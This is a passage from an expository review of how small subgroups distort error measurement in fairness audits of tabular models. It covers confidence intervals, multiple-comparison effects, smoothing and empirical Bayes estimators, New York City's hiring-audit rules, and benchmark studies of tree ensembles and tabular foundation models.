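A little more training helped the model identify more high-earning women without lowering overall accuracy. After 7.7 seconds of training, its accuracy rose by another 18 points on the women it had trained on but did not improve on new ones, so the later gains were mostly memorisation. Bachoc and colleagues advise longer training and larger networks, but for Adult these results support training only a little longer.

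In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) use a theory of ridge regression to study when a single model for all groups produces a larger gap in error between them than separate models would. They find that there may be a best penalty or training time for avoiding this, and that some differences in error between groups remain even when the model has more parameters.

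## Measuring error in a subgroup with few members

A shortage of records makes predictions less reliable and their error harder to measure. An auditor measures a model's error in a subgroup by comparing the model's predictions with known outcomes for members who were not in the training data. A subgroup with few members in the training data usually has few in the test data too.

Suppose a model is wrong about 8 of the 40 people in a subgroup, an error rate of 20%. The 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of samples, runs from roughly 10% to 35%. If the model is wrong about 800 of 4,000 people, the interval runs from roughly 19% to 21%. Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many people.

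Some error rates use only part of the subgroup. A model's *sensitivity*, the share of positives it detects, depends only on the members who have the target. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of predicted deaths among hospital patients, divided the patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance into 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients. Half of the groups had five deaths or fewer. If a model detects four of five deaths, the interval for its sensitivity is 38% to 96%, however many survivors the group contains.

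### The worst of many subgroups

An auditor who checks many small subgroups will probably find an alarming error rate in one of them, even if the model is equally accurate for all. The table assumes a true error rate of 20% in every subgroup and no overlap between subgroups.

| Subgroups checked | Highest error rate on average, 40 people in each | Highest error rate on average, 4,000 people in each |
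|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 21% |
| 50 | 35% | 21% |
| 500 | 41% | 22% |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't protect against this. An error rate of 35% among 40 people means 14 errors, with a 95% interval of 22% to 50%, which excludes the true rate. Medical researchers have the same problem when they search a trial for the patients who responded most strongly. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it as a "winner's curse", in which a subgroup chosen for its extreme estimate tends to have an estimate that is too extreme.

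The best remedy is to measure the chosen subgroup again on new people, but there may be no more people in a rare subgroup. Another remedy is to use wider intervals. With 50 subgroups, a 99.9% interval for each one keeps the chance that at least one interval misses its subgroup's true rate to about 5%. The interval for 14 errors in 40 then becomes 16% to 60%, which includes 20%. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of how language models treat invented people, limits false alarms across all 738 combinations it tests. Wider intervals also make real differences in small groups even harder to detect.

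Auditors can also check fewer subgroups. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) argues that auditors should choose groups to suit the context, such as those protected by law, instead of testing every intersection. This reduces false alarms but can miss a subgroup that nobody thought to include.

A related flaw is that measured gaps between small groups tend to be too large. If two groups of 40 both have a true error rate of 20%, their observed rates will still differ by about 7 percentage points on average. The size of a gap cannot be negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of disparity are too high for this reason and proposes a corrected estimator. Averaging the gaps from repeated audits does not remove the bias. In an example from *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026),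 averaging over ten periods cuts the standard deviation to 31.6% of its original value, but the estimates still center on the wrong number.

### How small samples distort common metrics

Most measures of a model's performance combine four counts: detected positives, missed positives, false positives and correct negatives. In a small group, these counts allow only a few possible scores.

Suppose a model is right about 90% of a group's members, and an auditor flags any group with a measured accuracy below 85%. The auditor will flag a group of six 47% of the time, because one error is enough. For a group of seven it takes two errors, so the chance falls to 15%. It rises to 38% for a group of 13 and drops to 16% for a group of 14.

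Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call these jumps "jaggedness". They found jaggedness in accuracy, sensitivity, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and several other metrics. The jumps were largest in metrics that are simple shares of the whole group, such as accuracy and the rate of positive predictions. The distortion can exaggerate a difference between groups or hide one.

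If the true accuracy is 90%, 59% of groups of five will score 100% and the rest will score 80% or less. Most groups of this size therefore look better than they are, and a few look much worse. This has been called a bias, but it is not one in the usual statistical sense, because measured accuracy averaged over many samples is correct at any group size.

Some metrics may be undefined because their formulas divide by zero. Briscoe and colleagues counted how often this can happen for 21 metrics. A group of ten people has 286 possible sets of the four confusion-matrix counts. Sensitivity is undefined for 11 of these sets. F1 is undefined for 66 if the auditor calculates it from precision and sensitivity, but for only one with a simplified formula. These totals can understate the problem because some sets are much more likely than others. With a target rate of 10%, 35% of groups of ten contain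 no positives, so their sensitivity is undefined.

Briscoe and colleagues propose a correction called *cross-prior smoothing*, which applies partial pooling to the four counts. The corrected share for each count is

$$\frac{c+\lambda r}{n+\lambda}$$

where $c$ is the group's own count, $n$ is its size, $r$ is the corresponding share among everyone else and $\lambda$ is the number of imaginary people added. They recommend a $\lambda$ of 5 to 20 and a comparison group of at least 100.

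Tests of the correction used COMPAS and the rebuilt census income data from Ding and colleagues. For each metric, the tests used a million samples at every size from 5 to 150 in each of ten groups. The correction reduced the average squared error for all 15 metrics. Without it, the distortion was considerable in samples of fewer than 50 people and negligible at around 100.

The correction can also hide a real difference. In the paper's COMPAS figures, the model is right about 62% of Black defendants and 70% of other defendants. With 20 Black defendants and a $\lambda$ of 20, the corrected accuracy would average 66%, which removes half the gap. If a group has no positives, its sensitivity is undefined without the correction. Its corrected sensitivity is that of everyone else, which contains no information about how well the model detects positives in that group.

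### Borrowing information across subgroups

Other methods use the data to decide how strongly to pool each group's error rate, as hierarchical models do for predictions.

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024), the method is *empirical Bayes*. It first fits a regression that predicts each group's error from the group's characteristics, then combines the prediction with the observed rate:

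$$\text{estimate} = \frac{A}{A+s^2}\times\text{observed rate} + \frac{s^2}{A+s^2}\times\text{predicted rate}$$

Here $s^2$ is the sampling variance of the observed rate, and $A$ is the variance of the true rates around the regression's predictions. Suppose the regression predicts an error rate of 12% for the group with 8 errors among 40 people, and true rates typically differ from the predictions by 5 points. The observed rate then gets 38% of the weight, and the estimate is about 15%. With 800 errors among 4,000 people, the observed rate gets 98% of the weight, and the estimate is 19.9%.

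In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) smooth the estimates within the regression. They fit a lasso with a term for each sex, age band and race, and another for each full combination. The penalty removes a combination's own term unless the data support it, so the estimate for a rare combination comes mostly from the terms for its sex, age band and race.

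One study tested structured regression and empirical Bayes on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 5,000 patients in the evaluation set, 620 were women over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Both methods were much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression's confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

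Borrowing information across subgroups did not always make estimates precise enough to compare them. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in the share of positive cases missed, but their intervals were so wide that they drew no conclusion about whether performance was equal.

The method also needs a sensible estimate of sampling variance. If an auditor calculates it from the group's own error rate, the estimate is zero for a group with no errors, and empirical Bayes gives that group's 0% error rate full weight. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the variance depends only on group size.

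Fogliato and colleagues, who mainly studied language models, also tested their empirical Bayes method on eight prediction tasks with tabular data. Five used census records from New York, one used COMPAS, and two used students' results in mathematics and Portuguese. They trained a model on half of each dataset and divided the other half into subgroups by characteristics such as race, age and sex. Empirical Bayes was at least as precise as both the observed rates and the regression alone in six of the eight tasks. The regression did better on COMPAS and the mathematics data, each of which had fewer than ten subgroups, too few to estimate the variation between groups well.

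That test kept only subgroups with at least 20 records, so it provides little evidence about the rarest combinations. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, the ones used here guarantee 95% coverage only on average across all the groups. They could miss the true rate much more often for a few unusual groups, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to find.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, extended this approach to nested categories, so that the estimate for a small group draws first on data from the most closely related groups. They also warn that smoothing does not correct a biased sample. When they made conversations that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as others, the error in estimated satisfaction persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less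 than 95% of the time.

### Separating disparities from noise

Another approach keeps each group's observed rate but counts only the part of a disparity that chance cannot readily explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which deals with intersecting groups, calls this part the *significant excess*. The excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval for the gap between a group and everyone else. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero.

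For example, suppose a model selects 30% of a group and 50% of a very large number of other people. In a group of 20, the 20-point gap is within the margin of error of a simple 95% interval, so the excess is zero. The gap exceeds the margin by about 6 points in a group of 40 and about 16 points in a group of 400.

The method takes its intervals from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which uses a standard large-sample test for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones. A related training procedure, SAFER, pushes the model harder to reduce a disparity when the evidence for that disparity is strong. This is meant to keep the model from losing accuracy by correcting differences that are due to chance. In tests with sparse groups, SAFER balanced accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods.

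When the excess is used as an audit score, dividing people into smaller groups or collecting less data widens the intervals and pushes the score towards zero. A model can therefore get a perfect score because there are too few records to show that it is unfair. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone" in which a group is too small for the test to reject the assumption of fairness. An audit that reports the excess should also report which groups are in that zone.

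### Groups too small to measure

Auditors often merge very small groups or leave them out. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) describe an earlier audit of a COVID-19 risk model in which they had to combine everyone who was neither white nor Black. This category included both Asian and American Indian patients, so the audit could not show any difference in error between them. Their newer method estimates a group's error from the overall error rate and can use outside records to learn who belongs to which group. The method assumes that group membership gives no further information about a patient's baseline risk once the other recorded features are known, but it still worked in simulations that broke this assumption.

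New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, but lets auditors leave small groups out of part of the calculation. The audit compares selection rates, not errors, using an *impact ratio*, a category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. Under *Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor may exclude a category with less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios. The published summary must still give the reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law, confirms the 2% limit and requires auditors to include all other categories.

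The rule's example shows why an auditor might want the exclusion. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects seven of them. Their impact ratio is 0.79, just below the 0.8 that US employers commonly treat as a warning sign. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (NYC DCWP, 2023) says the exclusion was one of the changes made after public comments. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) notes that it is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

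The main objection to removing small groups from the analysis is that audits exist partly to protect them. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* warns that removing them may marginalise them further. New York's requirement to publish the counts and selection rates partly addresses this concern, because readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves.

A percentage is also a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure. With the 168 applicants in another of the rule's examples, a category of four people is above the 2% limit, so the auditor must include it. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 1,900, even though that is enough people to estimate the category's selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. A minimum number of people, or a maximum width for the confidence interval, would be a better test.

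### What a subgroup error figure should report

An audit should report a subgroup's error rate with the underlying counts and a confidence interval. For sensitivity, the relevant count is the number of actual positives in the subgroup. The audit should also state how many subgroups the auditor checked and whether they chose this one before seeing the results. If the estimate uses data from other groups, the audit should also give the rate calculated from the subgroup alone.

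An audit that finds no difference should state how large a difference it could have detected. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical models, reports this figure and flags groups that are too small instead of testing them. If the overall error rate is 20%, a sample of 40 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 19 percentage points. A sample of 4,000 gives the same chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points. Because large samples can reveal trivial differences, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand how large a difference is acceptable.

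Anyone reporting an interval should also state what it covers. The intervals for 8 errors in 40 describe one trained model and account only for chance in which test records were chosen. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, repeatedly resample the data and retrain the model to see how much its fairness varies. This variation matters if an organisation plans to retrain its model, because the next version may make different errors in the same small subgroup.

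A usable entry in an audit might read: "The model made 14 errors among 40 people (35%), the highest error rate of the 50 subgroups checked. The interval, adjusted for 50 comparisons, is 16% to 60%. We have not yet repeated the measurement on new data."

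## What tabular benchmarks show about subgroup error

The most direct way to test the effect of rare combinations would be to sort new people by the number of training records in their cell, then compare error rates between small and large cells with similar target rates. But most tests on tabular benchmarks compare a few broad groups, such as women and men, and some measure how often a model predicts the target outcome instead of how often it is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on small groups. On COMPAS, Asudeh and colleagues found that a classifier with acceptable accuracy on a random test set could do badly for minority groups.

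### Sparsity and underprediction in Adult and COMPAS

O'Neill and Costello tested their theory of small-sample inference in 2023 by comparing sparsity with underprediction. They turned the categories in the Adult and COMPAS datasets into yes-or-no columns, such as "never married" or "works for local government". Each column splits its dataset in two, and they call the larger side the majority and the smaller side the minority. They kept a split if the minority had at least 100 people and both sides included people with the target. This gave more than 70 subsets across the two datasets.

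For each subset, they measured a decision tree's underprediction as *b*, where −0.2 means that the tree predicted the target for 20% fewer people than have it. They then correlated *b* with the subset's target rate, and with a score that combines the target rate and their sparsity measure (the number of distinct cells divided by the number of records).

| Dataset | Subsets | Correlation with target rate alone | Correlation with target rate and sparsity |
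|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Majority | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Adult | Minority | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Adult | All | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| COMPAS | Majority | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| COMPAS | Minority | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| COMPAS | All | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The target rate accounts for most of each correlation. Even in Adult's minority subsets, where sparsity adds the most, the target rate alone explains 24% of the variation (the squared correlation), while the combined score explains 31%.

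The gain for Adult's minority subsets may even be evidence against the theory. Subsets with low target rates have more underprediction, so *b* correlates positively with the target rate. If sparsity also caused underprediction, *b* would fall as sparsity rose, and adding sparsity to the score should weaken the correlation. If the score is a plain sum, as the paper's text describes it, the correlation can rise only if sparser subsets tend to have less underprediction than others with the same target rate. The 50% cut-off could produce this pattern, because it removes the fewest positives from the smallest leaves. It is uncertain whether the score is a plain sum, because the paper's formula, unlike its text, multiplies the target rate by a factor that varies between subsets.

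The subsets also overlap heavily. Each split puts everyone in Adult on one side or the other, so each person counts once per split. When the smaller side has 100 people, the larger side is 99.8% of the dataset, and any two subsets that large contain almost the same people. So the results carry much less information than 70 separate groups would. Even with 70 independent subsets, a correlation of 0.56 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.70.

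Each subset is also a broad group defined by one attribute. The test relates the group's average sparsity to its net underprediction, so it doesn't measure error in small cells or for people with rare combinations.

O'Neill and Costello themselves conclude that small-sample bias is not a major contributor to the COMPAS results. White defendants, the minority in that dataset, had more underprediction than non-white defendants, as the theory predicts, but ProPublica had attributed this difference to social factors in the data. O'Neill and Costello suggest that sparsity matters more in Adult because it has more features and therefore more combinations. In the versions they prepared for their 2026 paper, however, COMPAS is about nine times as sparse as Adult.

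### How often feature interactions occur

In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, researchers at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted a method from software testing (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The method checks whether a set of tests includes every combination of a few input values. For most software, one occurrence of each combination is enough, because the same inputs produce the same fault every time. A learning algorithm may need many examples of a combination before that combination affects the model, so the researchers measured how often each one occurs in the training data.

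In the invented table of 20 people, all eight combinations of sex, age and work occur at least once, so a check for missing combinations finds none. A frequency count shows that some occur four times as often as others.

The pilot used one open-source dataset and several classical machine-learning algorithms. Its main variable was *skew*, the imbalance in how often different combinations occur. It made three observations:

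- Performance may rise or fall with skew.
- Methods that rank features by importance do not predict the effect of skew.
- Adding more data may not remove the effect.

The first and third have plausible explanations. Skew could help if combinations common in training are also common among new cases, because the model then has the most data on the kinds of cases it will predict most often. Adding data reduces sampling error, but a combination held by 1% of people still makes up 1% of the records, so a model that must share weights between groups would still fit mainly the other 99%.

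The pilot measures rare combinations, which most of the other studies do not. But one dataset is too few to establish when skew helps or harms. The three observations are also about model performance, so they don't show which social groups have more errors.

### Seventeen kinds of model on eight datasets

Researchers have proposed many training methods to protect the worst-off subgroup. Until 2022, they had mostly compared these methods with neural networks, although tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) usually did better on tabular data. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared all three approaches, using more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model.

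The tree ensembles, which included random forests and XGBoost, were trained only to minimise average error. The main alternatives were neural networks trained with *distributionally robust optimisation*, which gives more weight to the groups or records with the largest errors. The comparison also included fairness methods, which adjust the data, the training or the predictions to make results more equal between groups.

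| Dataset | Records | Target | Attributes that define the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 499,350 | Income of at least $56,000 | Race, sex |
| ACS Public Coverage | 341,487 | Public health insurance | Race, sex |
| BRFSS | 175,745 | Diabetes | Race, sex |
| LARC | 169,032 | Student at risk of a poor grade | Under-represented minority, sex |
| Adult | 48,845 | High income | Race, sex |
| COMPAS | 7,215 | Reoffending | Race, sex |
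| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High crime rate | Income level, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Credit risk | Age, sex |

Each pair of attributes defined four groups, and the main measure was accuracy in the group where the model did worst. On six of the eight datasets, no other method beat the best tree ensemble. A robust neural network did better on Adult, and a fairness method did better on Communities and Crime. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly more accurate than the robust networks, both overall and in the worst group. Tree ensembles also took less compute to train and depended less on the choice of settings.

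This is good evidence for trying a tree ensemble before a specialised method, but weaker evidence about minorities, because the group with the lowest accuracy may not be small. In Adult, the lowest-accuracy group probably consists of men, who make up two-thirds of the dataset, because predicting "no" is nearly always right for women.

The groups are also broad. If race and sex were independent in Adult, the smallest group, non-white women, would still have about 2,300 people. A model could be accurate for most of them and unreliable for those with rare feature combinations. In the smallest datasets, such as German Credit, which has only 1,000 records for training and testing together, the best result from so many configurations is partly luck.

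Gardner and colleagues measured accuracy for groups, some of them small, but not for rare combinations of features. Trees may do well because they can separate a subgroup when enough records support the split. The results are compatible with that explanation, but the researchers did not test it.

### Hospital and cancer records

Clinical data show error by race and age in more detail. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks on four tasks. The two main tasks were predicting death in hospital, with 14,681 training records, and predicting death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis, with 199,000. About 13% of patients died in each of these two tasks' datasets.

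The hospital model detected 61% of deaths overall, but only 50% among Black patients, who made up 9.6% of the training records. Among Hispanic patients it detected 83%. The order was reversed in the breast cancer data, where the model detected 74% of deaths among Black patients and 61% among Hispanic patients.

Group size did not reliably predict performance. Men made up only 0.6% of the breast cancer records, about 1,200 people, yet the model did about as well for them as for women. It also detected 91% of deaths among patients aged 90 or over, another small group, compared with 58% among those in their forties. The oldest patients had a high death rate, which makes deaths easier to detect when the same cut-off is used for all ages.

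Only 9% of the deaths that the hospital model predicted for patients under 30, who made up 4% of the records, actually occurred, compared with 40% for all patients. This might reflect a shortage of young patients, but a low death rate could have the same effect. Overall, the model detects 61% of deaths and raises a false alarm for 12% of survivors. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 patients of whom 20 die, it would correctly predict about 12 deaths and wrongly predict about 118, so only about 9% of the predicted deaths would occur.

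Some of the differences may also be due to chance. In a group of 200 patients with the average death rate, about 27 would die. If the model detected half of these deaths, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from roughly 32% to 68%.

### Training for one group at a time

To improve predictions for a particular group, such as Black patients, Afrose and colleagues copied the records of group members who had the rarer outcome, such as death. They added the copies one set at a time, up to 19 sets, trained a model after each addition, and selected one that performed well for the group. Each group's model was still trained on the records of all patients.

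In groups where the original model did badly, tuning a model to the group raised the share of hospital deaths detected by 6% to 38%. In the breast cancer task, the improvement was up to 29.6%. For Asian patients with breast cancer, the share of deaths detected rose from 62% to 78%. Models tuned for Black and Hispanic patients detected only 55% and 58% of deaths among these Asian patients, so the benefit depended on matching the model to the patients.

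Matching did not always help, however. In the breast cancer task, the matching model detected the most deaths for five of the six groups tested. In the hospital task, it did so for only three of six, and the model tuned for Black patients detected the most deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients.

The paper also reports much larger gains, including 200% for hospital patients under 30, but these are relative to a weak baseline, the original model with a separate cut-off for each group. The separate cut-offs made predictions worse for some small groups, probably because Afrose and colleagues had to choose them from so few patients.

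Copying a group's records adds no new people, but it makes each death in the group count for more during training. This tends to raise the group's predicted risks, which has much the same effect as lowering its cut-off. Giving the original records more weight worked about as well as copying them, raising the share of deaths detected among Asian patients with breast cancer from 62% to 80%. Among breast cancer patients under 30, however, the average of the accuracies for deaths and survivors fell because the model was wrong about more survivors.

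These results show that one model with one cut-off can serve some groups badly, but they don't establish that a shortage of records caused the errors, because the remedy left the number of people unchanged. The study measured error in groups defined by one attribute, some of them small, but not in groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as young Black women.

### Models pretrained on other tables

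The models discussed so far all learn only from the dataset at hand. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network already trained on a large number of other tables, many of them synthetic. The user supplies labelled records, called the *context*, along with the new cases, and the model predicts the outcomes of the new cases without changing its weights.

In principle, this could help people with rare combinations, because the model may have learned from other tables how features usually combine. It could also fail in the same way as merging if those patterns do not hold for the subgroup.

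Tabular foundation models now lead the main tabular benchmarks. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that its largest model ranks first on eight benchmarks, with TabPFN-3.5, the latest version of a widely used foundation model, among its strongest competitors. The rankings compare results on whole datasets, so a model can lead them without being reliable for small subgroups.

*TabCUQ* (2026) examines how these models behave when the whole context is small. It separates variation between contexts (scatter) from systematic error that remains after averaging over many contexts (directional error). TabPFN frequently showed systematic error with small contexts, which the paper compares to the bias caused by regularisation. A rare combination within a large context may produce the same kind of error, but testing that would require results for individual cells.

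### Balancing the context

*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tested whether giving the model equal numbers of records from each group reduces the differences between groups. It compared random and balanced contexts for TabPFN on eight datasets, five of which used census records from Alabama. The last two columns give the percentage-point difference between the two groups in the share of positives detected.

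| Target | Records | Groups | Gap, random context | Gap, balanced context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | 22,268 | Sex | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Employment | 47,777 | Sex | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 19,492 | Sex | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Same address as a year ago | 8,625 | Sex | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Public health insurance | 18,525 | Sex | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Diabetes | 38,575 | Race | 1.8 | 2.4 |
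| Credit risk | 990 | Age | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Attractiveness rating (CelebA) | 202,599 | Sex | 12.0 | 13.2 |

The gap rose in five datasets and fell in three, and most of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. Kenfack and colleagues conclude that under-representation alone does not explain the disparities.

The test is less informative about minorities than this suggests. The five census tasks compare men and women, and neither group is small, so balancing barely changes the context. Even where one group is much smaller, balancing mainly drops people from the larger group, which raises the smaller group's share of the context but adds few or no new examples of its members.

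They also varied the size of the context from 100 to 5,000 records. TabPFN's accuracy rose substantially with more records, especially at the lower end of that range. The gaps between groups widened slightly at first and levelled off beyond about 700 records. The study measured only gaps between pairs of broad groups, so it cannot show whether people in small cells benefited from the extra records.

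### Higher accuracy with similar gaps

In a later comparison, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) covered newer models and far more tasks. They tested two foundation models and four classical ones on 120 census tasks, each with about 3,500 to 12,000 people. There was one task for each combination of five targets, eight US states and three ways of dividing people into two groups (by sex, race or age). They also used 12 tasks from other datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. The gap is again the difference between the two groups in the share of positives detected, in percentage points.

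| Model | Accuracy, 120 census tasks | Gap | Accuracy, 12 other tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 9.6 | 79.6% | 8.7 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 9.8 | 79.3% | 9.2 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 10.0 | 78.6% | 8.4 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 8.5 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 9.4 | 78.4% | 8.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 9.3 | 73.2% | 6.2 |

The averages give little support to the paper's suggestion that the foundation models' accuracy comes with a substantial loss of fairness. On the census tasks, all six models had average gaps between 9.3 and 10.0 points, with reported standard deviations of 9 or 10 points. The foundation models' rates of predicting the target also differed slightly more between groups, but this need not be an error if the groups' true rates differ.

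A more cautious reading is that the foundation models were more accurate but left the gaps about as large as before. The size of their advantage is also uncertain, because the classical models ran with default settings. None of the models received the sensitive attribute of the people whose outcomes they predicted, so they could not make different predictions for men and women who were otherwise alike.

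Kenfack and colleagues later pretrained a model that hides information about a chosen attribute. One version reduced the average gap on the census tasks to 6.5 points, but its accuracy was 72.9%, about the same as logistic regression's. Like the 2025 study, this one measures gaps between groups, not errors for rare feature combinations.

### When one subgroup is scarce

To make a subgroup scarce, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, removed 70% of its records from the training data. They then compared the results with those from an unaltered sample of the same size, 500 records. The subgroups were combinations such as women who work long hours, so this comes closer to testing rare combinations than comparing men and women does.

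The table gives the gap in error rates between groups, in percentage points, without and with the removal. The Bank dataset has 5,000 records and is different from the Bank Marketing dataset.

| Dataset | Scarce subgroup | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women who work long hours | 29 → 34 | 29 → 33 | 25 → 37 |
| Law | Minority students with high test scores | 49 → 33 | 33 → 23 | 41 → 27 |
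| Bank | High earners in middle age or older | 49 → 18 | 50 → 39 | 43 → 33 |
| Heart | Women with high cholesterol | 4 → 8 | 7 → 12 | 18 → 13 |

Making a subgroup scarce widened the gap in the Adult dataset but narrowed it in Law and Bank. Pretraining did not consistently protect against lower accuracy. In Adult, the accuracy of TabPFN, a pretrained model, fell from 86% to 81%, the same drop as the random forest's.

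The gaps in Law and Bank are averages for broad groups, such as men and women or people with different levels of education. Error among the people whose records were scarce could have risen while these gaps narrowed, so the results do not show that scarcity helped the subgroups. The Heart dataset has 303 records, so a sample of 500 must contain repeats. If copies of the same record were in both the training and test data, they would help to explain why TabPFN reached an accuracy of 97% or 98%.

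Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of data in Adult and Law from 500 records to the full datasets. With 500 records from Adult, TabPFN was more accurate than the classical models, and the rate at which it predicted the target differed less between groups. With more data, the difference in its error rates between groups rose moderately on Adult and fluctuated on Law. However, TabPFN used at most 5,000 records as context for each prediction, so the largest datasets did not give it more examples.

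Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tried to reduce error in the worst-off group directly. They study cases where a group is scarce in the training data but more common among the people the model is later applied to. They adjust how much attention the model gives to each record in the context, which for TabPFN-3 means changing only 0.016% of its parameters. The method does not require information about group membership.

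Across five benchmarks, this adjustment substantially raised average accuracy in the worst group compared with the unadjusted models, while accuracy averaged over groups remained competitive. It also improved worst-group accuracy on census income data and in four other foundation models. The adjustment uses the existing training data without adding data from more people, so a shortage of records cannot have been the only cause of the original errors. These results are again for whole groups, and a group's accuracy can improve while predictions for its rarest feature combinations remain poor.

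## Other causes of subgroup error and how to tell them apart

A model can have a high error rate in a subgroup even when the training data contain many similar people. At least four causes other than a shortage of records can produce the same gap in error rates between groups, and more data would not fix most of them.

### Four rival causes

The recorded features may predict the outcome less well for one group than for another. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied the credit reports of 50 million US consumers in *How Costly is Noise?*. They measured a credit score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who defaults as riskier than a random person who doesn't. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. A major reason for the gap was "thin" files, which cover few loans or few years. Collecting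 more thin files would not add information to each one.

Labels may be wrong more often for one group. Suppose 20 of every 100 women in a hospital's records have a disease, but doctors diagnosed only 15 of those 20. A model that learns to reproduce the diagnoses will miss the other five. If the test data have the same faulty labels, those five misses will count as correct predictions in an audit.

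Features that can stand in for group membership are called proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that sex can be predicted from the other features in the Adult dataset with an AUC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Proxies let a model learn a different pattern for each group, including a pattern of wrong labels, though they are not errors in themselves.

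The relation between features and outcome may also differ by group. *Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) gives the example of heart attacks, in which women are more likely than men to have shortness of breath, nausea, or back or jaw pain. A model trained mostly on men may give these symptoms too little weight.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error in group $a$ into three parts:

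$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

$$\left|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\right|$$

*Noise* ($N$) is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded features. *Bias* ($B$) is the part of the error that arises because predictions are consistently too high or too low, measured here relative to that best prediction. *Variance* ($V$) is the part that arises because predictions change from one training set to another.

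The split is simplest for squared error, with the target coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose the true rate in a cell is 30%. The table compares using the cell's own rate with merging the cell into a very large group whose rate is 20%.

| Estimate for the cell | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rate, 3 records | 0.21 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Own rate, 300 records | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.2107 |
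| Merged, 20% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.22 |

The variance of the cell's own rate is 0.21 divided by the number of records, so it shrinks as records are added. Noise stays the same because adding people doesn't add information about each person. Bias stays the same as long as the model merges the cell with the larger group.

Chen and colleagues recommend collecting more records if the groups differ in variance, changing the model if they differ in bias, and adding new features if they differ in noise. They also prove that when noise differs, a model can equalise the errors without new information only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions.

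In practice, the three parts are not fully separate. More data can also reduce bias, because a fixed penalty on a model's weights has less effect as the dataset grows. With the ridge penalty of 50 used earlier, a feature held by 1% of people keeps 17% of its true effect with 1,000 records and 66% with 10,000.

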